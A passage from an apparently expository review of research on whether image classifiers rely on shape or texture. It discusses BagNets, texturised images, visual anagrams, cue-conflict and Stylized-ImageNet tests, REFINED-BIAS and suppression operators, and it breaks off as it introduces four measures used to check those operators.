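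The derivation applies even less directly to a texturised image, which does not reorder the reference's features but matches their Gram matrix, the table of average products of filter responses. Suppose one filter responds with (2, 0, 0, 0) at four positions of the reference and with (1, 1, 1, 1) in the texturised image. The mean square is 1 in both, so the Gram matrices agree, but the means are 0.5 and 1, so the filter contributes twice as much to the class score in the second image. Adding a filter that always responds with 1 would fix this, because its average product with any other filter is that filter's mean, but the standard Gram matrix has no such filter. The arithmetic therefore does not imply that a classifier will classify texturised images accurately, and this has to be tested by experiment.

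### BagNets

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNet, a network that meets the condition. BagNet is a ResNet-50 with many of its 3×3 filters replaced by 1×1 filters, so that each final feature depends on a square of only 9, 17 or 33 pixels a side. The network turns each square into 2,048 numbers, and a linear classifier converts these into evidence for every class. The score for a class is the average of its evidence over all the squares, so a picture of five loose wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for "bicycle" than a picture of a bicycle.

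A 33-pixel square covers about 2% of the image, but the BagNet with squares of this size included the correct ImageNet label in its top five predictions for 87.6% of images. With 17-pixel squares, it did so for 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, an influential CNN from 2012. Older methods that also counted local features and ignored their positions had reached at most 75%.

Because the score is a plain average, Brendel and Bethge could see exactly which squares produced each answer. The network recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, since people like to photograph the fish while holding it up. It recognised book jackets by their lettering and confused them with printed T-shirts. It recognised flamingos by their beaks, which are small shapes rather than textures in Lettvin's sense. These tests preserve any local pattern, including small parts of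 objects.

BagNets show that a classifier can do well on ImageNet without using the layout, but they don't show whether ordinary networks work the same way. The class scores of the 33-pixel BagNet correlated at 0.88 with those of VGG-16, a CNN closely related to VGG-19, but two reasonably accurate classifiers would agree on many images however they worked. Brendel and Bethge call the correlation only a first hint, and went on to test VGG-16 with texturised images.

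### Texturised ImageNet photographs

VGG-16 scored 90.1% on the original photographs and 79.4% on texturised ones. (These are probably top-5 accuracies, since VGG-16's top-1 accuracy is only about 72%.) Its retained accuracy, meaning accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals, was 88%. The averaging argument does not explain this result, because VGG-16 passes its last features to layers with a separate weight for every position instead of averaging them. It could have learned to use the layout but apparently made little use of it.

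The test also favours VGG-16, because the synthesis matches statistics of VGG features. Brendel and Bethge report that the synthesis method does not work for ResNets and DenseNets, and that nobody fully understood why. They suggest that deeper networks combine information across larger distances, which would make them less like BagNets.

The other well-known result of this type comes from AnchorNet, a small network that Yang and colleagues designed to find the most informative squares in a photograph. The squares are 63, 95 or 111 pixels wide. A separate ResNet-50 classifies the squares one by one, and the sum of its softmax values decides the label. Accuracy was 71.1% on ImageNet validation photographs and 62.5% on texturised versions made with VGG-19, so retained accuracy was again 88%.

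Yang and colleagues argue that texturising should in theory have no effect, since the order of the squares does not influence the decision. The loss of 8.6 percentage points shows that this argument is incomplete. Texturising creates new squares that match the original only statistically, rather than just rearranging the existing ones. The result is also weaker evidence of insensitivity to layout than a BagNet's would be, because a 111-pixel square is half as wide as the photograph and can contain a whole bird, and the ResNet-50 can use the arrangement inside it.

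### ImageNet-Texture

In *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics*, Ge, Mishra and colleagues (2021) made a texture version of every ImageNet photograph and got a very different result. They took two crops from each photograph, usually 96 pixels wide, one from the centre and one from a random place. An algorithm that uses no neural network then filled a new image pixel by pixel, copying each pixel from a spot in the crops whose surroundings resembled the pixels already filled in nearby.

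A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs labelled only 9.3% of these images correctly, compared with about 76% of ordinary photographs, so it retained about 12% of its accuracy. The 9.3% was relatively high among the networks tested. In 343 of the 1,000 classes, accuracy was below 2.5%.

Three differences could explain the gap between 88% and 12%. First, two 96-pixel crops hold at most 37% of the pixels in a 224-pixel photograph, so they often miss informative parts. Second, copying by local resemblance tends to break up larger structures such as faces, which VGG features from deeper layers can preserve. Third, the tests used different networks. Ge and colleagues found that VGG networks generally did better on the texture images than other architectures, which fits the idea that VGG relies unusually heavily on local patterns. My guess is that the crops and the copying matter most, but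 testing one network on both kinds of image would settle it.

Accuracy also varied widely between classes. It was above 50% in 15 classes, including window screen and rapeseed. A field of rapeseed has no distinct outline, so a person would also have to rely on its texture. None of the 15 classes belongs to the 16 everyday categories that Geirhos and colleagues used, so a test restricted to those categories would miss the cases in which texture is a sensible cue.

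### How people do on texture-matched objects

Brendel and Bethge, like Yang and colleagues, state that people find texturised photographs hard to recognise, but they support this with examples, not measurements. Echavarria, Nasr and Tootell (2016) did measure recognition of similar images, for a brain-imaging project described in *Smooth versus Textured Surfaces*. They wanted images that had the low-level features of everyday objects but that nobody could identify, and they used a naming test to confirm that they had succeeded.

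One study began with 32 greyscale photographs of single objects, such as a mug. It scrambled each object's outline into a new, meaningless contour, filled the contour with noise, and adjusted the noise to match the object's Portilla–Simoncelli texture statistics. Five people saw each image for one second and chose the original object from four labels. They were right on 93% of the intact objects but did no better than chance (25%) on the texture-matched ones.

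With only five people, the test had little power to detect a small ability to recognise the objects. But the average was slightly below 25%, so there was no sign of one. The researchers showed all the intact objects first, to stop people from working out what the synthetic images depicted.

The experiments behind this result and VGG-16's 79.4% are too different to show that the network detects something people cannot. The people saw grey objects without backgrounds, and many everyday objects have smooth surfaces that do little to identify them. VGG-16 was tested with colour photographs that included backgrounds, and its variants matched far more statistics. It might well fail to recognise a mug from surface texture alone too, and people might recognise a texturised leopard from its coat. A fair comparison would use the same images and the same choice of labels for both.

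### Visual anagrams

A texturised leopard has no correct label other than "leopard", so it is unclear what a good classifier should answer. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem with pairs of images made from the same 16 square pieces, arranged to show a different animal in each image. One image might show a wolf and the other an elephant. A model that gives both images the same label is excessively invariant.

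A diffusion model paints the two animals at once:

1. The researchers choose two animals and a fixed rearrangement of a four-by-four grid.
2. The diffusion model looks at a noisy image and predicts what noise to remove to make it look more like the first animal.
3. It looks at the rearranged version of the same image and makes the equivalent prediction for the second animal.
4. The program puts the second prediction back into the original order, combines it with the first and removes some of the noise.
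5. Repeating steps 2 to 4 produces a picture that works in both orders.

The test set has 72 pairs of images drawn from nine animals, including bear, frog, turtle and wolf. A model's Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which it labels both images correctly. Random guessing would succeed on one pair in 81. A model that ignored layout completely would score zero, because it would give both images in a pair the same label.

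Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models. The scores varied widely, even between models with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs.

| Model | Main source of training signal | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | Configural Shape Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BagNet, 9-pixel squares | ImageNet labels | 41.4% | 2.8% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel squares | ImageNet labels | 55.1% | 1.4% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | ImageNet labels | 61.3% | 5.5% |
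| ViT-B/16 | Category labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14, a ViT | Unlabelled images | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions | 75.0% | 77.8% |

ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. The highest-scoring models came close to the human score, which Doshi and colleagues measured by showing people each image for 750 milliseconds, followed by a mask of random grey pixels. So the description of image classifiers as blind to layout was fair for VGG-16 but is out of date for the best recent image encoders (networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use). All 86 models are classifiers or encoders, so the scores don't measure how a vision-language model that answers in sentences would do, even if it contains one of these encoders.

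Doshi and colleagues credit the training objectives of the leading models. That may be right, but SigLIP and DINOv2 also learned from much larger image collections than the ViT-B/16 in the table. They may also be more familiar with the style, because the prompts asked for paintings in simple black paint on a grey background, and web collections contain many more paintings and drawings than ImageNet does. A useful control would be a set of animals in the same style that do not also have to serve as pictures of something else. If ResNet-50 failed on those too, layout would not be the reason for its low score.

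The seams could also provide information, because neighbouring pieces join differently in the two images. The BagNets are a control for this because their squares straddle the seams. They still score near chance, which rules out cues up to 33 pixels wide. A larger cue could still involve only part of the animal, such as a face that forms where four of the 64-pixel-wide pieces meet. A smaller flaw in the matching is that the full images are 256 pixels wide but the models receive only the central 224, so a piece loses a 16-pixel strip at the border that it would keep in the middle.

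To see how a ViT solves the task, Doshi and colleagues restricted the attention in one layer of DINOv2 at a time. The score fell sharply, most of all in the middle layers, when each patch could draw information only from patches up to one or two steps away, but hardly changed when it could use only patches further away. The low-scoring ViT-B/16 depended less on distant patches. Doshi and colleagues call the important connections long-range, but two steps in DINOv2 are only 28 pixels, less than half the width of a puzzle piece. The experiment shows that the model combines information from beyond each patch's immediate neighbourhood, but not that it uses the whole animal.

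A comparison of activations supports the broader claim. In EVA-CLIP G/14, another encoder trained with captions, early layers produced similar activations for images that shared pieces. Just past the midpoint, activations began to be more similar for images of the same animal than for images of different animals, and by the last layers shared pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, shared pieces affected similarity more than a shared category did in every layer.

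### Do textures predict errors on real photographs?

All of these images are artificial. In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) tested whether texture also explains a classifier's mistakes on unaltered photographs. They first showed ImageNet classifiers the generated images of the Prompted Textures Dataset and recorded the predicted labels. ResNet-50 labelled over 25,000 of the texture images with more than 96% confidence. Grids were labelled as window screens, and waffled textures as waffle irons.

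From these answers they computed a Texture Association Value for every pair of texture and object:

TAV = P(object | texture) × P(texture | object) × (1 − H₁) × (1 − H₂)

The first factor is the share of images of the texture that the model labels as the object. The second is the share of the model's answers for the object that come from that texture. H₁ and H₂ are entropies, which measure how widely the texture's answers spread over objects and the object's over textures. The value is high only if the two go together and neither goes with much else. (The entropies need to be on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise, two widely spread distributions would give two negative factors and a falsely positive product.)

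The next step assigns each real photograph the texture whose row of association values most resembles the model's softmax output for that photograph. Hoak and colleagues call the most common texture among a class's photographs the class's dominant texture. Models were up to 66 percentage points more accurate on photographs that had their class's dominant texture than on those that did not. In ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 photographs that classifiers confidently mislabel, over 90% had a texture other than their class's dominant one. Hoak and colleagues conclude that texture bias explains why such photographs exist.

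The conclusion doesn't follow, because the method infers the photograph's texture from the model's output instead of measuring it in the photograph. A model that uses only outlines might mistake a dragonfly for a honeycomb. Its output would then resemble the row for whichever texture goes with honeycombs, so the method would assign that texture to the photograph and count the mistake as a texture error. Most photographs that the model misclassifies will be assigned the "wrong" texture whatever caused the mistake, and ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because models misclassify them.

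Hoak and colleagues checked the assigned textures against people's judgments. Ten graduate students each looked at 200 validation photographs and picked the best match from four textures, one of which was the method's choice. They agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Agreement was over 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but only 13% for "cobwebbed". This gives the method some support, but it would also assign "hairy" to a dog that the model correctly recognised by its shape, and a student would agree. The check also used ordinary validation photographs, most of which a good model labels correctly, whereas the claim is about errors. The case would be much stronger if people labelled the textures in ImageNet-A without knowing the model's answers and those labels predicted its mistakes.

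### Sufficient does not mean necessary

The texturised photographs and BagNets show that local patterns can be enough for a correct label, at least for some networks and many classes, but this does not mean that the network ignores shape in ordinary photographs. A classifier that could recognise a leopard from its coat alone, and equally well from its outline alone, would pass every texture test described here and still use both cues whenever both were present.

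Brendel and Bethge have more direct evidence about photographs with their layout intact. They covered squares in a grid, about a quarter of the image in total, and measured how far the class score fell. They then covered the same squares one at a time and added up the drops. If a network only adds up local evidence, as a BagNet does, the two results are equal. For VGG-16 they were nearly equal when the covered parts were more than 30 pixels apart. In deeper and more accurate networks, the effect of covering one part depended more on what else was visible, so adding up local evidence describes these networks less well.

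How much a model needs texture also depends on the labels. Ge and colleagues trained networks with a penalty for treating a photograph like a jumble of its own patches, which made them rely less on local patterns. At one strength of the penalty, accuracy at naming a dog's breed fell from 72.9% to 67.6%, while accuracy at recognising that it was a dog fell only from 97.8% to 97.7%. The remaining cues can't fully replace the coat for identifying the breed, but either local patterns or the other cues seem to be enough for recognising a dog. To find out which the model relies on more for that label, a tester needs images in which the two conflict.

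## Tests that set shape against texture

A cue-conflict image has the shape of one category and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. A classifier's label can't match both, so it indicates which cue the classifier followed. On the best-known set of these images, people nearly always choose the shape's category, while CNNs from 2018 mostly chose the texture's. Later measurements agree. But flaws in both the images and the scoring make the test a poor guide to how much a model uses either cue.

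### Style transfer

*A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) introduced style transfer, the method behind these images, as a way to render a photograph in the style of a painting. It combines the Gram loss, which compares averages over all positions and so ignores layout, with a content loss, which compares responses position by position. If Fᵢₖ is the response of filter i at position k in the new image, and Pᵢₖ is the corresponding response in the photograph, the content loss for a layer is

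C = ½ Σᵢₖ (Fᵢₖ − Pᵢₖ)²

Suppose two filters respond to the photograph with (1, 0, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 2), and to the new image with (2, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 2, 1). The same pairs of responses occur in both images but at different positions, so the Gram matrix is the same and the Gram loss is zero. All eight responses have changed by 1, so the content loss, which is half the sum of the squared changes, is 4.

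The program adjusts the pixels, as in texture synthesis, to minimise the weighted sum αC + βE, where E is the Gram loss measured against a second picture. For the cat with elephant skin, C is measured against a photograph of a cat and E against a photograph of elephant skin.

For the content loss, Gatys and colleagues used a deeper layer, which preserves the objects and their arrangement but not the exact pixels. Matching the responses of an early layer would reproduce the cat photograph almost pixel for pixel and leave no room for another texture. The result also depends on the relative weights of content and style. A heavy weight on style leaves hardly anything of the photograph, while a heavy weight on content keeps the photograph clear but matches the style poorly. Gatys and colleagues acknowledge that content and style can't be completely separated. Usually no image satisfies both constraints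 perfectly, so the balance between cat and elephant may vary from one image to the next.

### The cue-conflict set

Geirhos and colleagues started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of the 16 everyday categories, and 48 photographs of textures, three for each category. For an animal, the texture was usually a patch of skin or fur. Bottles have no distinctive surface, so a "bottle texture" was a picture crowded with bottles. The researchers kept only source images that all four CNNs in the study labelled correctly.

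The researchers used 1,280 of the 7,680 possible pairings of these sources, five for each combination of a shape category and a texture category. They left 80 of the 1,280 out of the analysis because the shape and texture categories were the same.

Ten people each classified all 1,280 images. They saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then a mask of random noise, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. (The paper's main text gives 300 milliseconds for the image, but the session length in its appendix is only consistent with 200.) They were instructed to click on the category they saw and told there was no right or wrong answer.

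The score counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = N(shape) / (N(shape) + N(texture))

| Viewer | Shape bias |
| --- | --- |
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

ResNet-50 assigned the label "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9% for an image of a cat with elephant skin. The next two most probable labels were a lemur and a black swan.

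Two control experiments tested whether people could change their strategy. People told to ignore the texture answered almost exactly as before, and those told to report the texture still named the shape much of the time, so the preference for shape is at least partly involuntary. A ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, another large photo collection, had a similar texture bias to the networks trained on ImageNet, so that bias was not specific to ImageNet.

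### Training on Stylized-ImageNet

If CNNs prefer texture because it is enough to classify ImageNet images, training them on images with uninformative textures should change that preference. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which every photograph has the style of a randomly chosen painting. They made it with a faster style-transfer method than the one they used for the test images, partly so that the result would not depend on a single technique.

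The table shows top-5 accuracy, with the training set named first.

| Network | ImageNet → ImageNet | ImageNet → Stylized | Stylized → Stylized | Stylized → ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel squares | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel squares | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

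The BagNets, which add up evidence from small image patches, do much worse on the stylised images even after training on them. Stylising therefore removes much of the local information that makes ImageNet easy. The ResNet-50 trained on stylised images had a shape bias of 81%, so a CNN's architecture does not prevent it from preferring shape.

Some of the 82.6% accuracy may be left over from earlier training, because Geirhos and colleagues report in their appendix that they began from networks already trained on ImageNet. The figure is therefore weaker evidence than they suggest that features learned on stylised images transfer well to photographs.

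They also claimed that a stronger shape bias makes a network more accurate and robust. In one set of tests, the stylised ResNet-50 did better than the ordinary one on almost every kind of distortion, with blurring as the exception. They trained two other networks on both image sets, then trained one of these further on ImageNet alone. The claim can be checked because Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the shape bias of those two networks in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. Corruption error in the table is an average over 15 kinds of damage, such as noise and fog, and lower is better.

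| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | Corruption error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 22% | 76.1% | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 81% | 60.2% | 77.3 |
| Both | 37% | 74.6% | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet alone | 23% | 76.7% | 73.8 |

The network with by far the highest shape bias has a slightly worse corruption error than the ordinary network. The only network that is more accurate than the ordinary one on ImageNet has almost the same shape bias as the ordinary one. It is also better at locating objects, scoring 75.1 on a standard detection test against 70.7. Stylised images clearly helped, but these numbers don't support shape bias as the reason, and greater variety in the training images is a more plausible one.

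### Where the texture bias comes from

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) began by testing whether shape is harder for CNNs to learn than texture. They used Navon figures, in which small copies of one letter form a different, larger letter. The large letter is the shape and the small one is the texture, so the two cues differ only in scale. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to classify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet learned the large letter with less data and training time.

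That suggests ImageNet training is the cause, possibly because of random cropping. Standard training uses a randomly chosen part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of it. Such a crop of a leopard usually contains rosettes but rarely a complete outline. When Hermann and colleagues used only central crops, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, though its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

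They then altered the appearance of the training photographs, adding one change at a time. Each row below includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Training | Shape bias | Answers that match the shape | Answers that match the texture | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
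| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes applied more often | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| Longer training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The final network classifies more by shape than by texture, even though it wasn't trained on stylised images. Answers that matched the shape more than tripled, so the higher score isn't just due to worse texture recognition. Accuracy on human-drawn sketches also rose, from 22.4% to 30.5%.

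Architecture and training objective affected shape bias less. Replacing the filters of a ResNet-50 with local attention left the shape bias at about 20%. SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same photograph, scored 37.0%, while an ordinary ResNet-50 tested in the same way scored 21.9%. But a network trained with labels on the same kinds of altered photographs scored 40.4%, so the alterations probably explain SimCLR's result.

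Networks with a texture bias still represent shape, but their final layers make limited use of it. Hermann and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the last convolutional layers' activations for cue-conflict images. In ResNet-50, these classifiers identified the shape 66.2% of the time and the texture 80.9% of the time. In AlexNet, they identified shape more often than texture.

### Does shape bias predict robustness?

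Later comparisons of many networks mostly contradict the claim that shape bias makes networks more robust in general. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) found that networks with a stronger shape bias were usually more robust to changes of style but less robust to noise. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) also found no general link between shape bias and robustness. Networks with a shape bias near 50% were the most resistant to adversarial examples.

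Studies disagree on how ImageNet accuracy relates to shape bias. Gavrikov and Keuper found that accuracy fell steadily as shape bias rose. Hermann and colleagues had found that the two rose together among 16 accurate models, although their augmentation experiments showed a trade-off. Kim and colleagues reproduced both patterns and see them as a sign that the cue-conflict test is unreliable.

Gavrikov and Keuper compared networks with the same architecture but different training, where strong alterations to the images can raise shape bias and lower accuracy. Hermann and colleagues compared 16 models with different architectures but the same training settings, and a better architecture may extract more shape information. The negative correlation in the first study and the positive one in the second can therefore both be real, and neither shows that shape bias itself changes accuracy.

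*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reported that adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to increase its error, gives CNNs a strong shape bias. Doshi and colleagues compared shape bias with their Configural Shape Score, the share of visual-anagram pairs in which a model names both animals. Stronger adversarial training raised the shape bias but left the Configural Shape Score unchanged. Training on stylised images had little or no effect on the score. Across all their models the two measures correlated at 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other.

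### Problems with the images

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to how Geirhos and colleagues set up the test.

Style transfer carries over colour and pieces of contour as well as texture, so an image with a "chair texture" may contain recognisable parts of chairs. A classifier that answers "chair" could then be responding to shape. This problem is most serious for manufactured objects, because the images used as their textures showed many whole objects.

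The second objection is that style transfer covers the whole image with the new texture, including the area that was white in the object photograph. If the cat fills a third of the picture, the other two thirds contain elephant skin and no cat. If a CNN averages its features over all positions, the average will therefore contain far more evidence for the elephant, even if the network weights shape and texture equally where both are present.

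In one control, Geirhos and colleagues cut textures to the outline of an object and left the background white. The CNNs' texture bias was weaker on these images, as the objection predicts. But the outline is also sharper against white, so the lack of background texture may not be the only reason.

The third objection is that people may have looked for matching shapes because they answered by clicking on icons that show each category as a silhouette. The control with texture instructions doesn't rule this out, because it used the same icons. But the icons would need to have had a very large effect to explain a gap between 96% and 22%.

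Kim and colleagues support the first objection with a test on many networks. They compared accuracy for each category on the cue-conflict images with accuracy on silhouettes and edge drawings. Shape accuracy mainly followed accuracy on the edge drawings, and texture accuracy was also related to accuracy on shape-only images. If style transfer separated the cues cleanly, shape accuracy would follow accuracy on both silhouettes and edge drawings, and texture accuracy would follow neither.

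They add that the two cues often differ in strength. Elephant texture makes a keyboard unrecognisable, and a clock texture hides a bear. They asked 22 people to name both cues in each image, and the people named 78% of the shapes correctly but only 42% of the textures. Geirhos and colleagues had found that people recognised almost all of the texture photographs, so style transfer seems to have made many of the textures hard to identify. Some of the human preference for shape must therefore arise because people could not name the texture.

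### Problems with the score

Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a model recognises either the shape or the texture. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model that names 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures. Its shape bias is 80%, the same as for a model that names 80% of the shapes and 20% of the textures. Hermann and colleagues found that the standard ResNet-50 matched neither cue on 40% of the images, all of which the score excludes.

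The ratio can also rise because a model has become worse at recognising texture. Kim and colleagues found this when they reduced the precision of networks' stored numbers, down to 2 bits. ImageNet accuracy fell and shape bias rose. A tester who saw only the shape bias would wrongly conclude that reducing precision had made the networks more like people.

A smaller problem is that scores from different papers are only comparable if the papers combine categories in the same way. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) uses the same formula but normally reports the median over categories. Suppose a model gives 9 shape answers and 1 texture answer in one category, 1 of each in a second, and 10 shape and 40 texture answers in a third. The median shape bias is 50%, but pooling all the answers gives 32%.

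Kim and colleagues also object to the restricted set of labels. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", but rabbits are not among the permitted categories, the test records "cat" and credits the network with a shape it ranked second. In their model-by-model results, the restriction usually has a small effect on the ratio. For example, using all 1,000 labels lowers ResNet-50's shape bias from 22.2% to 19.4%. The test restricts the labels so that networks have the same 16 options as people.

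### REFINED-BIAS

Kim and colleagues propose a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which tests the two cues in separate images. Ten of its 20 classes have a distinctive shape, such as hourglass and clock, and the other ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberry and brain coral. Each class has 300 source images, for a total of 6,000.

To make a shape image, a program finds the object, blurs its interior to weaken the texture, and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, it cuts patches of four sizes from inside the object and rearranges them, so none of the outline remains. The researchers then removed unsatisfactory images by hand, although their main conclusions were the same without this step.

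The score uses the rank of the correct label among all the network's labels. Shape sensitivity is the average of 1/rank over the shape images, and texture sensitivity is the same average over the texture images. If the correct label ranks first, second and hundredth on three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.50. Plain accuracy would be 0.33 and would treat second place and hundredth place alike. A preference score is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

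To check the images, the researchers had 66 people classify the new images and 22 others classify the old ones. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if everyone gives the same answers and 0 if people agree only as often as they would by chance.

| | REFINED-BIAS, shape | REFINED-BIAS, texture | Cue-conflict set, shape | Cue-conflict set, texture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
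| Agreement between people (kappa) | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| People's accuracy | 99% | 87% | 78% | 42% |
| Average accuracy of CNNs, all labels allowed | 46% | 63% | 4% | 21% |

The new images are much easier to recognise, but the comparison overstates their advantage. Kim and colleagues chose classes that are easy to identify from one cue, while the old categories include cars and boats, which are hard to identify from their surfaces. People also had to find two cues in each old image but only one in each new image.

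REFINED-BIAS and the old test give different results for several networks. On REFINED-BIAS, an ordinary ResNet-50 has a sensitivity of about 0.56 to shape and 0.57 to texture, so it has hardly any preference. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 has a shape bias of 74% on the old test, but its sensitivities to shape and texture are 0.43 and 0.50, both lower than the ordinary network's. Another ResNet-50, trained on mixtures of photographs, has a shape bias of only 19% on the old test, but its sensitivities are 0.75 and 0.69, both higher than the ordinary network's.

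Among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, higher sensitivity to either shape or texture correlated with higher ImageNet accuracy. Among CNNs with different architectures, those whose features use larger image windows were more sensitive to shape. The BagNet that uses 9×9-pixel squares scored only 0.05 for shape but 0.72 for texture. Swin and CMT, two ViT variants that combine local and global processing, were more sensitive to shape than plain ViTs.

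Kim and colleagues also tested OpenCLIP, a family of encoders trained on images with captions, and DINOv2, a family trained without labels. On the old test, only one of three OpenCLIP models showed a significant preference for either shape or texture. On REFINED-BIAS, every model in both families preferred shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) similarly found that guidance from language moved encoders markedly towards shape on a cue-conflict version of TinyImageNet, a reduced ImageNet. The high Configural Shape Scores of caption-trained encoders are stronger evidence that they use shape, because poor texture recognition doesn't raise those scores. None of these experiments tested a vision-language model that answers in sentences.

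REFINED-BIAS is seriously limited as a measure of preference because none of its images contains a conflict between shape and texture, and its shape and texture images come from different classes. A preference score above 0.5 means a model recognises drawings of hourglasses and clocks better than patches of strawberry and coral, but we can't infer from it how the model would classify an hourglass covered in strawberry skin. The two sensitivities are informative separately, but their ratio has no neutral value.

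Its validation is also partly circular. Kim and colleagues decided in advance which kinds of training should increase shape preference, then counted agreement as success. They expected adversarial training to have no effect, which was the point in dispute. Doshi and colleagues' results support that expectation, but not the expectation that training on stylised images would increase shape preference. Such training raised shape sensitivity on REFINED-BIAS but hardly affected the Configural Shape Score. The two tests probably measure different abilities, since a network can recognise a contour drawing from a few distinctive parts but needs the arrangement of the pieces to tell visual anagrams apart.

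### What a conflict test measures

Geirhos and colleagues had good reason to use style transfer, because the resulting images, such as a cat with elephant skin, have shading, colour and fine detail, like the photographs that the CNNs had learned from. The team's silhouettes and edge drawings were purer tests of shape, but much less like those photographs.

The defence only partly succeeds, because stylised images are unfamiliar to CNNs too. The ordinary ResNet-50 ranked the right label in its top five for only 16.4% of Stylized-ImageNet images. Kim and colleagues reply that their contour drawings are now clear enough for CNNs to recognise 46% of them, but they achieved this partly by selecting suitable classes.

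A conflict test measures preference, meaning which cue determines the classifier's answer when shape and texture indicate different classes. This is useful to know if the classifier might be given images of objects such as a leopard-print sofa. Preference is different from reliance, which is how much accuracy depends on a cue when nothing contradicts it. Burgert and colleagues point out that a cue may determine the answer in a conflict test because it is more conspicuous, even if accuracy doesn't depend on it, so they suppressed one cue at a time instead.

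## Tests that remove shape, texture or colour

A suppression test weakens one kind of information in an image, such as texture, and measures how much accuracy a classifier loses. The loss shows how much the classifier relies on that information, which can differ from the preference it shows in a conflict test, where shape and texture indicate different classes. A classifier that labels every leopard-print sofa "leopard" prefers texture to shape, but it does not rely on texture if it still recognises almost every real leopard by its outline after a filter has smoothed away the rosettes.

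Burgert and colleagues concluded from suppression tests that CNNs rely mainly on shape, although Geirhos and colleagues had found that CNNs prefer texture. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same kind of test that CNNs rely more on texture. Burgert's and Jiang's teams removed the cues in different ways, which probably explains much of their disagreement.

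### How to weaken one cue

| Operator | Cue | What it does to the image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patch shuffle | Shape | Cuts it into a grid of squares and puts them in random order |
| Patch rotation | Shape | Turns each square but leaves it in its place |
| Grid distortion | Shape | Stretches and squeezes the cells of a grid, so the picture warps without breaking |
| Gaussian blur | Texture | Replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it |
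| Bilateral filter | Texture | Averages in the same way, but gives less weight to pixels of a very different colour |
| Greyscale | Colour | Keeps only the brightness |
| Channel shuffle | Colour | Swaps the red, green and blue values |

The two texture operators differ most at outlines. Suppose a pixel at the edge of a leopard's back has the value 100, two neighbours on the coat have 96 and 104, and a neighbour in the sky has 220. A plain average of the four is 130, which blurs the outline. If the bilateral filter gives the sky pixel no weight, the average is 100 and the outline stays sharp.

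The size of the squares determines what patch shuffle removes. In an image 224 pixels wide, a 3×3 grid has squares about 75 pixels wide, which can hold a leopard's whole head. Burgert and colleagues call shuffling at this size global shape suppression. A 6×6 grid has squares about 37 pixels wide, which break up the head but leave most rosettes whole. They call shuffling at this size local shape suppression.

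Jiang and colleagues used grid distortion instead of patch shuffle, because shuffling creates seams and mixes pieces of the background into the object. Albumentations implements grid distortion as *GridDistortion*, whose two main settings are the number of cells along each side and the limit on how far they can shift. Unlike patch shuffle, grid distortion keeps neighbouring parts next to each other, so a distorted leopard has a misshapen head that is still attached to its neck. The two methods therefore remove different shape information, although both count as shape suppression.

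### Checking what an operator removed

Burgert and colleagues checked their operators with four measures, two for texture and two for shape:

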